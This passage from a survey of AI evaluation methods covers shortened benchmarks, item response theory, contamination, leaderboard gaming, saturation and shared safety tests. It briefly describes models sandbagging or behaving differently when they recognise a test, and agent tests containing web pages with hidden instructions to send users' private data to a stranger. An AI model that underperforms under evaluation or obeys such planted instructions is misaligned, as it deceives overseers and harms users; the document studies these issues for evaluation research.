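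With a tenth of the questions per scenario, the order of the models was nearly the same, and with one in 400 the models still fell into the same small groups. Removing whole scenarios, however, made the ranking much less reliable. Perlitz and colleagues therefore advise against saving money by dropping datasets, the method the organisers of BIG-bench used to make its Lite version.

Giving each question just one of HELM's three sets of solved examples, chosen at random, would have cut computation by more than half without reducing reliability.

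A quarter of the computing was enough to rank models two places apart in the right order more than 95% of the time on average, but adjacent models often swapped places even when the full suite was run. Perlitz and colleagues conclude that for HELM "discussing the top model is pointless". Part of the problem was ranking by win rate, which made the order of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model depend on whether a weaker Cohere model was in the comparison.

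### Flash-HELM

Perlitz and colleagues used these findings to design Flash-HELM, which tests every model on a small number of questions and uses more only for those near the top. It divides the ranking into five tiers: first place, places 2–4, 5–9, 10–19, and 20 or lower. It measures a model's rank more precisely in the higher tiers.

A new model starts with a sample of 20 questions. Suppose this puts it in 30th place, give or take six. Even its best plausible rank, 24th, is in the bottom tier, so the test stops. If the model might belong in a higher tier, it moves on to 50 questions, then 200, then 1,000, and finally the whole suite.

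The team tried this on seven models it had not used in designing the method. The models' ranks were close to those from the full suite, with up to 200 times less computing. One would expect about that reduction if a weak model answers 20 questions in each of the 16 scenarios, or 320 in total instead of HELM's 65,000.

Flash-HELM saves the most on low-ranked models, which few people want to measure precisely. The top-ranked model, often the one an outside tester cares about most, goes through every stage, so there is no saving on it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that low-ranked models are important in safety testing, where Flash-HELM would measure them least precisely.

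### Item response theory

Flash-HELM picks its questions at random. Other methods choose the questions that reveal most about a model, using item response theory, the statistics behind exams such as the American SAT. Its usual form gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. The table applies the formula to two invented questions.

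| Question | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Model with ability 0 | Model with ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% |

Question 2 is much better at telling these models apart. A tester estimates a new model's ability by finding the value of θ that makes the model's answers most probable, and question 2 counts for more in that estimate. A model that gets only question 1 right has an estimated ability of about −0.1, while one that gets only question 2 right has about 1.7, though both would score 50% on an ordinary test. Two answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation works with hundreds.

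The tester can also use the formula to choose the next question. A question's Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the answer reveals about a model of a given ability. For a model with ability 1, it is 1.0 for question 2 and 0.05 for question 1. For a weak model with ability −2, question 1 is about six times as informative as question 2, which the model would almost certainly get wrong.

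To estimate a and b for each question, researchers need item-level results from many models that have already been run on the whole test. *BayesAME* (2026) says reliable estimates require hundreds or even thousands of models. Few testers publish such results, as Batzner and colleagues note, so most of this research relies on existing full-test results from HELM and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

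### MMLU in 100 questions

An earlier paper, *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023), shortened tests without item response theory. It found pairs of questions for which a model's confidence in the right answer to one predicted its confidence in the right answer to the other well. A single question, called an anchor point, could therefore represent a whole group. On six classification benchmarks, one to 30 anchor points ranked 87 model-prompt combinations more accurately than the same number of random questions. But the method needs the model's probabilities, so it cannot be used on many commercial models.

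Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) needed only right-or-wrong marks for most of the tests in *tinyBenchmarks*. They collected the marks of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and used three quarters of the models to fit a version of the formula that allows for several kinds of ability. They then grouped MMLU's 14,000 questions into 100 clusters, each containing questions that made similar demands on a model, and took the question nearest each cluster's centre as its anchor.

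A new model answers only those 100 questions, and the software uses the answers to estimate its full score in two ways. One is a weighted average, in which the anchor of a cluster containing 280 of the 14,000 questions counts for 2%. For the other, the software estimates the model's abilities from the 100 answers and uses the formula to predict how it would do on the remaining 13,900. The final figure combines both estimates, giving more weight to the predictions if they were accurate for earlier models.

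On MMLU, the estimate was off by about 2 percentage points on average and almost never by more than 4. For the whole leaderboard, 180 questions replaced 29,000. Polo and colleagues also tested the method on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance, whose strengths are unusual. Its accuracy fell only slightly.

For a model that gets 70% right, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 330 random questions, so choosing questions carefully cut the number needed to about a third in this case. Most of the 140-fold reduction comes from accepting a less precise score. An average error of 2 points is small enough for checking progress during training, but too large for deciding between two models a point apart.

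### Choosing questions during the test

An adaptive test picks each question based on the model's answers so far. It starts with a rough guess at the model's ability, asks the most informative question for that level, updates the estimate and repeats. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to six models at various stages of training. With 100 questions per benchmark, the adaptive scores changed about a fifth as much from one saved version of a model to the next as scores from tinyBenchmarks did. They were also slightly better at predicting how a model would rank on a different benchmark of the same skill.

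Measuring a question's difficulty ordinarily requires many models to answer it, and testers must keep adding questions to replace ones that have leaked into training data. Truong and colleagues instead trained a program to predict difficulty from a question's text, using HELM results for 172 models on 22 datasets. They call this amortized calibration because the work of training the program is spread over all later questions. The predicted difficulties worked about as well as measured ones in a simpler formula that gives all questions the same discrimination.

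In simulations, adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random testing to reach the same reliability, and up to 86% fewer. The simulated test takers behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so savings with real models could be smaller.

For an auditor, being able to compare models that answered different questions may be more useful than running fewer questions. For example, two hospitals that can't share patient records might each test a model on their own cases. When Truong and colleagues gave a model deliberately easy or hard sets of questions, its average score rose and fell with the set, but its estimated ability stayed close to the figure from the full benchmark.

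*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) has since applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks, treating each reply as safe or unsafe. The advantage was most striking on AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk. Six prompts, chosen adaptively for each model, reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. Random selection caught up by about 50 prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it did just as well from the start, and on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, it was the quickest way to reach a correlation of 0.9.

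A correlation of 0.91, which Spagliardi and colleagues calculated over ten models at a time, also allows many ranking errors. If the first and second of ten models swapped places, as did the third and fourth and so on down the ranking, the correlation would still be 0.94. Six prompts can therefore separate the safest models from the least safe but cannot rank models of similar safety.

The study covered only single replies. For tests of agents, which act over many steps, Hugging Face puts the known savings at 2- to 3.5-fold.

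### When the new model is better than the old ones

All the methods that use earlier results assume a new model will resemble the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this assumption on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They first fitted each method to a random three quarters of the models and tested it on the rest. They then fitted each method to the weaker half and tested it on the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points when a new model answers 50 questions.

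| Method | Random split | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Anchor Points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random questions with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The most accurate method on familiar models was among the worst on stronger ones, with an error of almost 13 points. Regression estimates how scores on the subset relate to scores on the full test, and it has to extrapolate that relationship for a model better than any in the data used to fit it. The plain average uses no information about old models, so it was unaffected. Only the method in the last row still beat the plain average on stronger models. It predicts the model's answers to all the questions, then uses the sampled answers to correct for errors in those predictions.

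Zhang and colleagues also write that a plain average of twice as many random questions beats every method, even on familiar models. Their averages don't quite support this. The plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best method had an error of 2.7 with 50. The claim is roughly right for tinyBenchmarks, which also had an error of 3.3 with 50 questions. Doubling a small random sample can therefore give most of the benefit without item-level results from other models.

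Polo and colleagues had seen little loss of accuracy when they tested their method on the newest models in their data. The two results are compatible, because those models came out soon after the ones used for fitting, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately left a gap in ability between the two groups. Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in ability could cause errors, and recommended refitting the method regularly with newer models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which predicted a model's scores from a few benchmarks, found that new HELM Lite models were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones, whichever method it used to select the benchmarks. A similar study, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), found that running a few benchmarks on the new model improved predictions more than adding data on more old models.

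### Failures too rare for a short test

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000. A tester who asks one random question has a 0.999 chance of seeing no dangerous answer. If the tester asks n independent questions, that chance is 0.999ⁿ.

| Random questions | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 14,000 | less than 0.001% |

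With 100 questions, the tester will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. If the model fails none of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Missing a rare failure barely affects a ranking, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 changes a model's score by 0.1 points, which would rarely move it past a rival. But a developer who claims that a model will not give instructions for making a poison is wrong if it does so even occasionally. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests would give out the instructions about 1,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Full-length suites can also miss rare failures. The full HarmBench set that Spagliardi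 and colleagues used has 400 requests, so a complete run would miss a one-in-1,000 failure about two times out of three.

Choosing questions for how well they rank models can make a shortened test more likely to miss a new model's failures. When Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed subsets to reuse for every model, they first discarded prompts with almost no variation in the replies. With at most 82 models per benchmark, these were prompts on which every model behaved alike. Discarding them is sensible for ranking, because they cannot separate the models. But a new model might fail on a prompt that every earlier model handled safely, and the shortened test would no longer include that prompt.

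A single ability score can also mask a specific weakness. For example, a model may refuse direct requests for harmful information but obey instructions hidden in a web page. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be one trait. The six AIR-Bench prompts can cover at most six of its 314 risk categories. The methods also need questions whose difficulty is already known. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that such questions may not exist for new benchmarks or for safety-critical tasks that require full coverage.

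An auditor can still use a short test to find common failures or to decide which models need closer study. The auditor could then use the computing saved for thousands of varied attempts to provoke the failure that the developer claims to have ruled out.

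## Contamination, gaming and saturation of public suites (2023–2026)

A test measures little if the model has already seen the answers, and anyone can read the questions in a public suite, including the developers whose models it ranks. But outsiders can check a suite's scores, and any corrections to them, only if its questions and scoring code are public. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models on its Open LLM Leaderboard because its software had been rejecting correct answers to some difficult maths problems over their formatting. The average score on that test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

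### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, and BIG-bench's marker string did not reliably prevent this. It can also happen during fine-tuning. Hugging Face reported in 2024 that some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, two of the tests on its leaderboard. GSM8K comes with training questions. Using them isn't cheating, but it makes the score a poorer guide to how well a model does other maths.

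Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It gets all the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell that the extra eight points came from memorisation.

One way to check for contamination is to test the same skill with unfamiliar questions. When Hugging Face added a harder maths test in 2024, models that did well on GSM8K generally did well on the new test too, but a few with high GSM8K scores scored almost zero. That is a reason to suspect contamination but not proof, because the new test used competition problems and required a very specific answer format, which some chat models failed to follow. GPT-4's base model reproduced the BIG-bench code, which is stronger evidence of contamination.

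A benchmark can have both contamination that raises scores and grading errors that lower them. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's automatic checks rejected working solutions, and that results increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the software projects in the test.

### Training for a known test

A developer can prepare a model for a test even if nobody knows the exact questions in advance. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, lets visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, which predict how often model A will beat model B:

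P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

In spring 2025, Meta customised a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to appeal to human voters and entered it on LMArena's site. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

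In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on Arena data can help. They fine-tuned models with a fixed training budget and varied the share of examples from the Arena. Raising this share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks.

ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the experiment therefore provides no evidence about human votes on the Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, though that may not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts. The experiment still shows that on a fixed test, training on similar prompts can more than double a model's win rate without making it much better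 at anything else.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of those models.

### Submitting the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues also found that developers could privately test several versions of a model on the Arena, which published a rating only for the version the developer released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before Llama 4 came out.

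This would help even if all the versions were identical, because some would get higher ratings by luck. The table shows how far the highest rating would exceed the true rating on average if each rating had a standard error of 10 points.

| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

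Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere to the Arena. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly answered that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who can discard the lower rating benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. In one passage, "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions; in another, it reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce LMArena's figure, since the calculation behind the table gives the same result if the standard error is 5 points. The simulations by Singh and colleagues also let the versions differ in quality, and LMArena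 argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That argument holds if the model voters prefer is also better for other purposes, which the Llama 4 case gives some reason to doubt.

New votes gradually remove the part of an Arena rating that is due to luck. The public questions in a fixed benchmark stay the same, so if a developer uses them to pick the best of 50 versions, anyone who reruns them will get much the same inflated score.

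LMArena says that its policy on private testing has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test models privately. Willison complained that its first response ignored the main problem, that the discarded scores stayed secret. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every result and to limit private testing to, for example, three versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's rating as "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and LMArena has its own reputation to protect. Publishing every score would still be the better remedy, because readers could then judge the effect of selection.

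### Why Hugging Face replaced and then closed its leaderboard

By mid-2024, the Open LLM Leaderboard had ranked more than 7,000 models. Hugging Face gave three reasons for replacing the leaderboard's tests. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so these tests had become too easy. Some newer models showed signs of contamination. The tests also contained errors, including wrong answers in the MMLU key.

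The second edition opened in June 2024 with six harder tests, including GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question instead of four. Another, MuSR, uses long puzzles generated by an algorithm, such as murder mysteries. The best model at launch, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged only 43 out of 100.

Part of this drop came from a new averaging method, which first rescales each test so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. Suppose model A scores 52% on a test with two options per question and 0% on one with written answers, while model B scores 40% and 10%. The plain averages are 26 for A and 25 for B. After rescaling, A's 52% becomes 4, because guessing alone would give 50%, and B's 40% becomes 0. The averages are now 2 and 5, so B leads. This order makes more sense because neither model did meaningfully better than chance on the first test.

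The second edition lasted about nine months. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard on 13 March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. It had evaluated more than 11,000 models across the two editions, according to its *OpenEvals* page. In a post on Hugging Face the next day, burtenshaw listed leaderboards run by other groups and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". A user replied that these leaderboards mainly covered models from established developers, and that people training their own models no longer had anywhere to compare them.

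In February 2026, Hugging Face introduced a system in which developers and users submit scores, with a badge for results that others can reproduce. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) reports that scores had passed 91% on MMLU and 94% on GSM8K, while some models with excellent scores still failed at practical work. The new system is easier to keep up to date, but scores without a badge can't be checked, which is the problem that led Hugging Face to build the leaderboard.

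### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, most of which major developers had used in their own reports or other researchers had cited widely. For each one, they compared the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and saturation index = e^(−R²)

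SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the gap is small compared with this error, the index is close to 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on the study's formula for standard error, which replaces the number of questions with its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The formula treats the test as having 100 questions, so the standard error is about 4 points and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. The usual statistics would therefore easily separate two models on a test that the study's method would classify as highly saturated.

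Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full number of questions instead. The benchmarks' saturation ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The index also measures only the spread among the top five models. The study classes BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, although leading models had passed 90% on it by early 2025.

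Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the age trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Tests with written answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

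The study also found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to have had much chance of showing a benefit even if there was one. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole sample, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated.

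### What a score is supposed to measure

Saturation matters mainly because a near-perfect score on a maths test doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do maths. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as conscientiousness directly, so they have to show that the answers to a questionnaire reflect it.

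Most of the tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM Capabilities give no credit for "I don't know", as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out. A model that can reliably answer 60% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score about 70%. A model that can reliably answer 65% and responds "I don't know" to the rest will score 65%. The test ranks the first model higher, although it can reliably answer fewer questions and gets about 30% wrong. The second model might well be safer for a hospital that needs one to answer medical questions.

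Psychologists usually combine many measurements to estimate a trait. The thesis "Quantifying construct validity" applies this approach to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A standard statistical model from psychology found one dominant factor behind the scores, which mostly reflected the size of the language model, though it could be mistaken for general intelligence. The thesis proposes an alternative model that accounts for size and measurement error separately. This model predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis more accurately than an existing method based on how performance grows with scale.

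According to the thesis, combining many flawed benchmarks should improve the estimate because of the law of large numbers. This works only if their flaws are unrelated. If a training dataset contains answers to several of the benchmarks, or all the benchmarks reward guessing, the average will have the same bias.

### Getting easy questions right every time

An average can also hide how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times.

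The strictest score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. If the model answered one question correctly five times out of six, its ordinary accuracy on that question would be 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those six answers avoid the mistake, so the estimated chance of four correct answers is 33%. Multiplying the estimates for the four questions gives the family's score.

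The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual average is much higher because mistakes tend to fall on the same questions. About 73% of all wrong answers were on visual perception tasks.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had failed it, so the gap doesn't show how often these models fail at easy tasks in general. Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' accuracy on single tries, but they did not answer the variants, so the gap also doesn't show that the models are less consistent than people. The study does show that a nearly saturated test can separate models again if the tester repeats the questions and requires consistent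 answers. Among 12 leading and smaller models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

### Models that recognise a test

Repeated questions don't help if a model behaves differently because it can tell it is taking a test. It might recognise a public question from its training data, or notice that a situation looks artificial. It could then refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have answered. It could also do worse than it can on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

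For example, a model might give harmful instructions in response to 5% of the requests it doesn't recognise as tests and none of those it does. If it recognises 80% of the test questions, its measured failure rate will be 1% (0.2 × 5%), a fifth of the rate users encounter.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 cites evidence that some models are starting to underperform during safety testing, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). This behaviour, called sandbagging, makes a model look less capable, whereas contamination usually makes it look more capable. A low score on a public test of dangerous skills therefore does not establish that a model lacks them. New questions prevent a model from recognising the exact wording, but it may still recognise them as a test.

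### Private, refreshed and varied questions

Keeping questions private makes it harder to train on them. Kelly and colleagues published 28 of their 136 families and kept the other 108 secret. Outsiders can see what the test is like, and the organisers can compare a model's scores on the two parts to look for contamination. The comparison is rough, because chance could produce a gap of up to about 14 points for a model that gets 86% of families right.

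Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Before publication, Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families that had passed their check with human raters. They discarded 115, or 46%, because of unclear wording, wrong answers, faulty variants or problems with automatic marking. Outsiders can't check the 108 secret families for any remaining problems.

Private questions may not stay private either, because a tester has to send them to the model. Singh and colleagues note that a company running its own model for the Arena can collect every prompt the model receives. A developer can also collect the questions from a secret benchmark run through its API, unless it agrees not to keep the prompts and the tester can trust that promise. As a compromise, researchers must request access to GPQA's questions and agree not to publish them as plain text. This keeps the test open to inspection but relies on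 thousands of people following the rules.

Refreshing the questions limits how long a leak can do harm, but makes it harder to compare models over time. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, guarantees comparable scores only within one version. Old scores stay on its leaderboard, labelled with the version that produced them. If a company has withdrawn a model, nobody can test it on the new questions. Item response theory can link versions that share some questions, but those questions must then stay in use longer.

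Variants of a public question can show whether a model has memorised a particular wording, and outsiders can write them without the original authors' help. Someone still has to check that each variant has the right answer and is about as hard as the original. Developers can also generate thousands of variants for training. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between tests that generate questions from templates and other tests.

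A test may eventually need to be retired. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) suggests four grounds: saturation, a high error rate, a task that no longer matters, and assumptions that no longer hold. Retirement can also recover some of the openness lost by keeping a test private, because the organisers can then publish the questions with the models' answers and let outsiders check the old scores.

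## Shared safety tests and the minimum for trust (2024–2026)

Few people ran safety tests, unlike the exams and maths problems on which developers compete. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, cites a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024.

The Stanford team behind HELM Safety picked five benchmarks and searched for published results for 24 prominent models, a total of 120 model-benchmark pairs. It found current results for 17 pairs and results for an older version of the model for another nine. For the remaining 94, neither the developers nor the benchmarks' creators had reported anything. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had no results on any of the five benchmarks. Some of their developers had reported results on other tests, so the gaps don't mean that they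 had skipped safety testing. But customers usually couldn't compare two models on the same test.

### What HELM Safety measures

In November 2024 Stanford filled the gaps by running all five benchmarks on all 24 models.

| Benchmark | Size at launch | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 multiple-choice questions | Social bias |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | Refusal of blunt, obviously harmful requests |
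| HarmBench | 321 prompts | Refusal of harmful requests, such as help with cybercrime |
| Anthropic Red Team | 38,961 attacks | Resistance to prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | Ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous |

Together the tests cover six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The team worked from a list of risks based on developers' own usage policies, which makes it harder for a developer to object that the tests impose someone else's values. But the six risks concern only what a model writes, so the tests don't cover what an agent might do with access to, for example, a bank account.

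BBQ has an answer key, while a language model rates each reply on the other four benchmarks. According to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue entry for the HELM data, these ratings become scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a partly safe reply can score in between. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its five results.

HELM's version of a benchmark can differ from the original. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM sends each harmful request unaltered, while the original test disguises the requests with 16 attack methods and uses a different model as the judge. A high HELM score therefore shows that a model refuses plain requests, but not that it would resist someone determined to get around its safeguards. HELM scores are also not comparable with scores from the original test.

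### Open software and an industry grade

HELM Safety offers a fixed set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute instead released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. The *Inspect* documentation lists built-in support for tool use, multi-turn conversations, and grading by another model. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a companion collection of benchmarks written by outside contributors, which now has more than 200 tests.

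The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect and that other government institutions use it. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, which has tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated effort among the reasons. Using the same software lets one group run another's test without rewriting it, but it does not make their results comparable, because such groups still write tests of their own.

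Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit, offers two open tools. AI Verify checks AI systems against internationally recognised principles, and Moonshot runs benchmarks on language models, much as Inspect does.

The foundation also helped to develop AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association best known for tests of computing speed. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, weapons, privacy, defamation and bad financial advice. Several specially trained language models jointly classify whether each reply breaks the rules, and people check a small share of the classifications. The chatbot receives one of five overall grades, from Poor to Excellent, and a grade for each hazard.

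MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first results. Two Claude 3.5 models were among those that received a grade of Very Good, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B received Good. Someone choosing a chatbot for a small business can understand these grades without knowing what a benchmark is.

AILuminate is only partly open. Developers can see a set of practice prompts, but the official grade comes from hidden ones. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that developers get no advance access to those prompts or to the models that judge the replies. This makes the grade harder to game but harder for outsiders to check.

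The working group behind AILuminate was open to anyone and chose the hazards by consensus. Its members included employees of Google and Meta, whose models the benchmark grades. Their involvement probably makes the industry more willing to accept the results, but it also gives companies a say in what counts as a hazard for their own products.

Version 1.0 tested only single exchanges in American English. MLCommons has since added French and is working on Chinese and Hindi. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, from MLCommons, mentions a planned reliability standard for agents.

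### What happened when governments ran the same tests

For a benchmark to serve as a minimum standard, two competent testers should get about the same result. National AI institutes have checked this in a series of joint exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results for GSM8K, a school maths test, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

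| Team | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after correction | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | no change | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | no change | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results differed by up to 6.5 points. They shared their code and the model's replies, and traced the differences to how each team's software extracted the answers and the limit it set on reply length. After Singapore's correction, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

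The gap on SQuAD2.0 came from deliberate choices. The US team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions. The Singapore and UK teams used basic instructions and no reasoning, though Singapore's prompts included four solved examples. The model would have met a pass mark of 80 in the US test and missed it in the other two. A standard that sets a required score on a benchmark therefore also has to specify how much effort testers should put into getting the model's best performance.

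Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the exercise's aim as a better shared way of testing across languages.

The third covered agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on two models that attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger. Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, so differences in software could not affect the results. The institutes then read the records of the agents' actions and marked each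 task pass or fail.

The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out.

Marking the results caused more trouble than the software did. Two language models judged every task alongside human annotators, and they disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The models were usually more lenient. In one case, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human annotators also disagreed with one another about whether the same behaviour was harmful. One borderline question was whether an agent may send a patient's personal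 data to a doctor without removing the name. More careful software cannot settle such questions, because people first have to agree on the rule. In a follow-up exercise, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, the testers looked more closely at these disagreements and designed more realistic tasks.

A separate part of the third exercise tested hacking skills. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks. They agreed on a common set-up, gave the models ten attempts at each task, and changed one setting at a time. Most changes, including removing one of the agent's tools, made little difference. The number of attempts mattered more, because on one of the two benchmarks the models solved 49% and 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others. Two testers who each made a single attempt could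 easily have got different results.

These exercises were meant to improve testing methods. The report by Seah and colleagues helps other testers, but it identifies the models only by letters, so customers can't use it to choose one.

### What guidance and law now require

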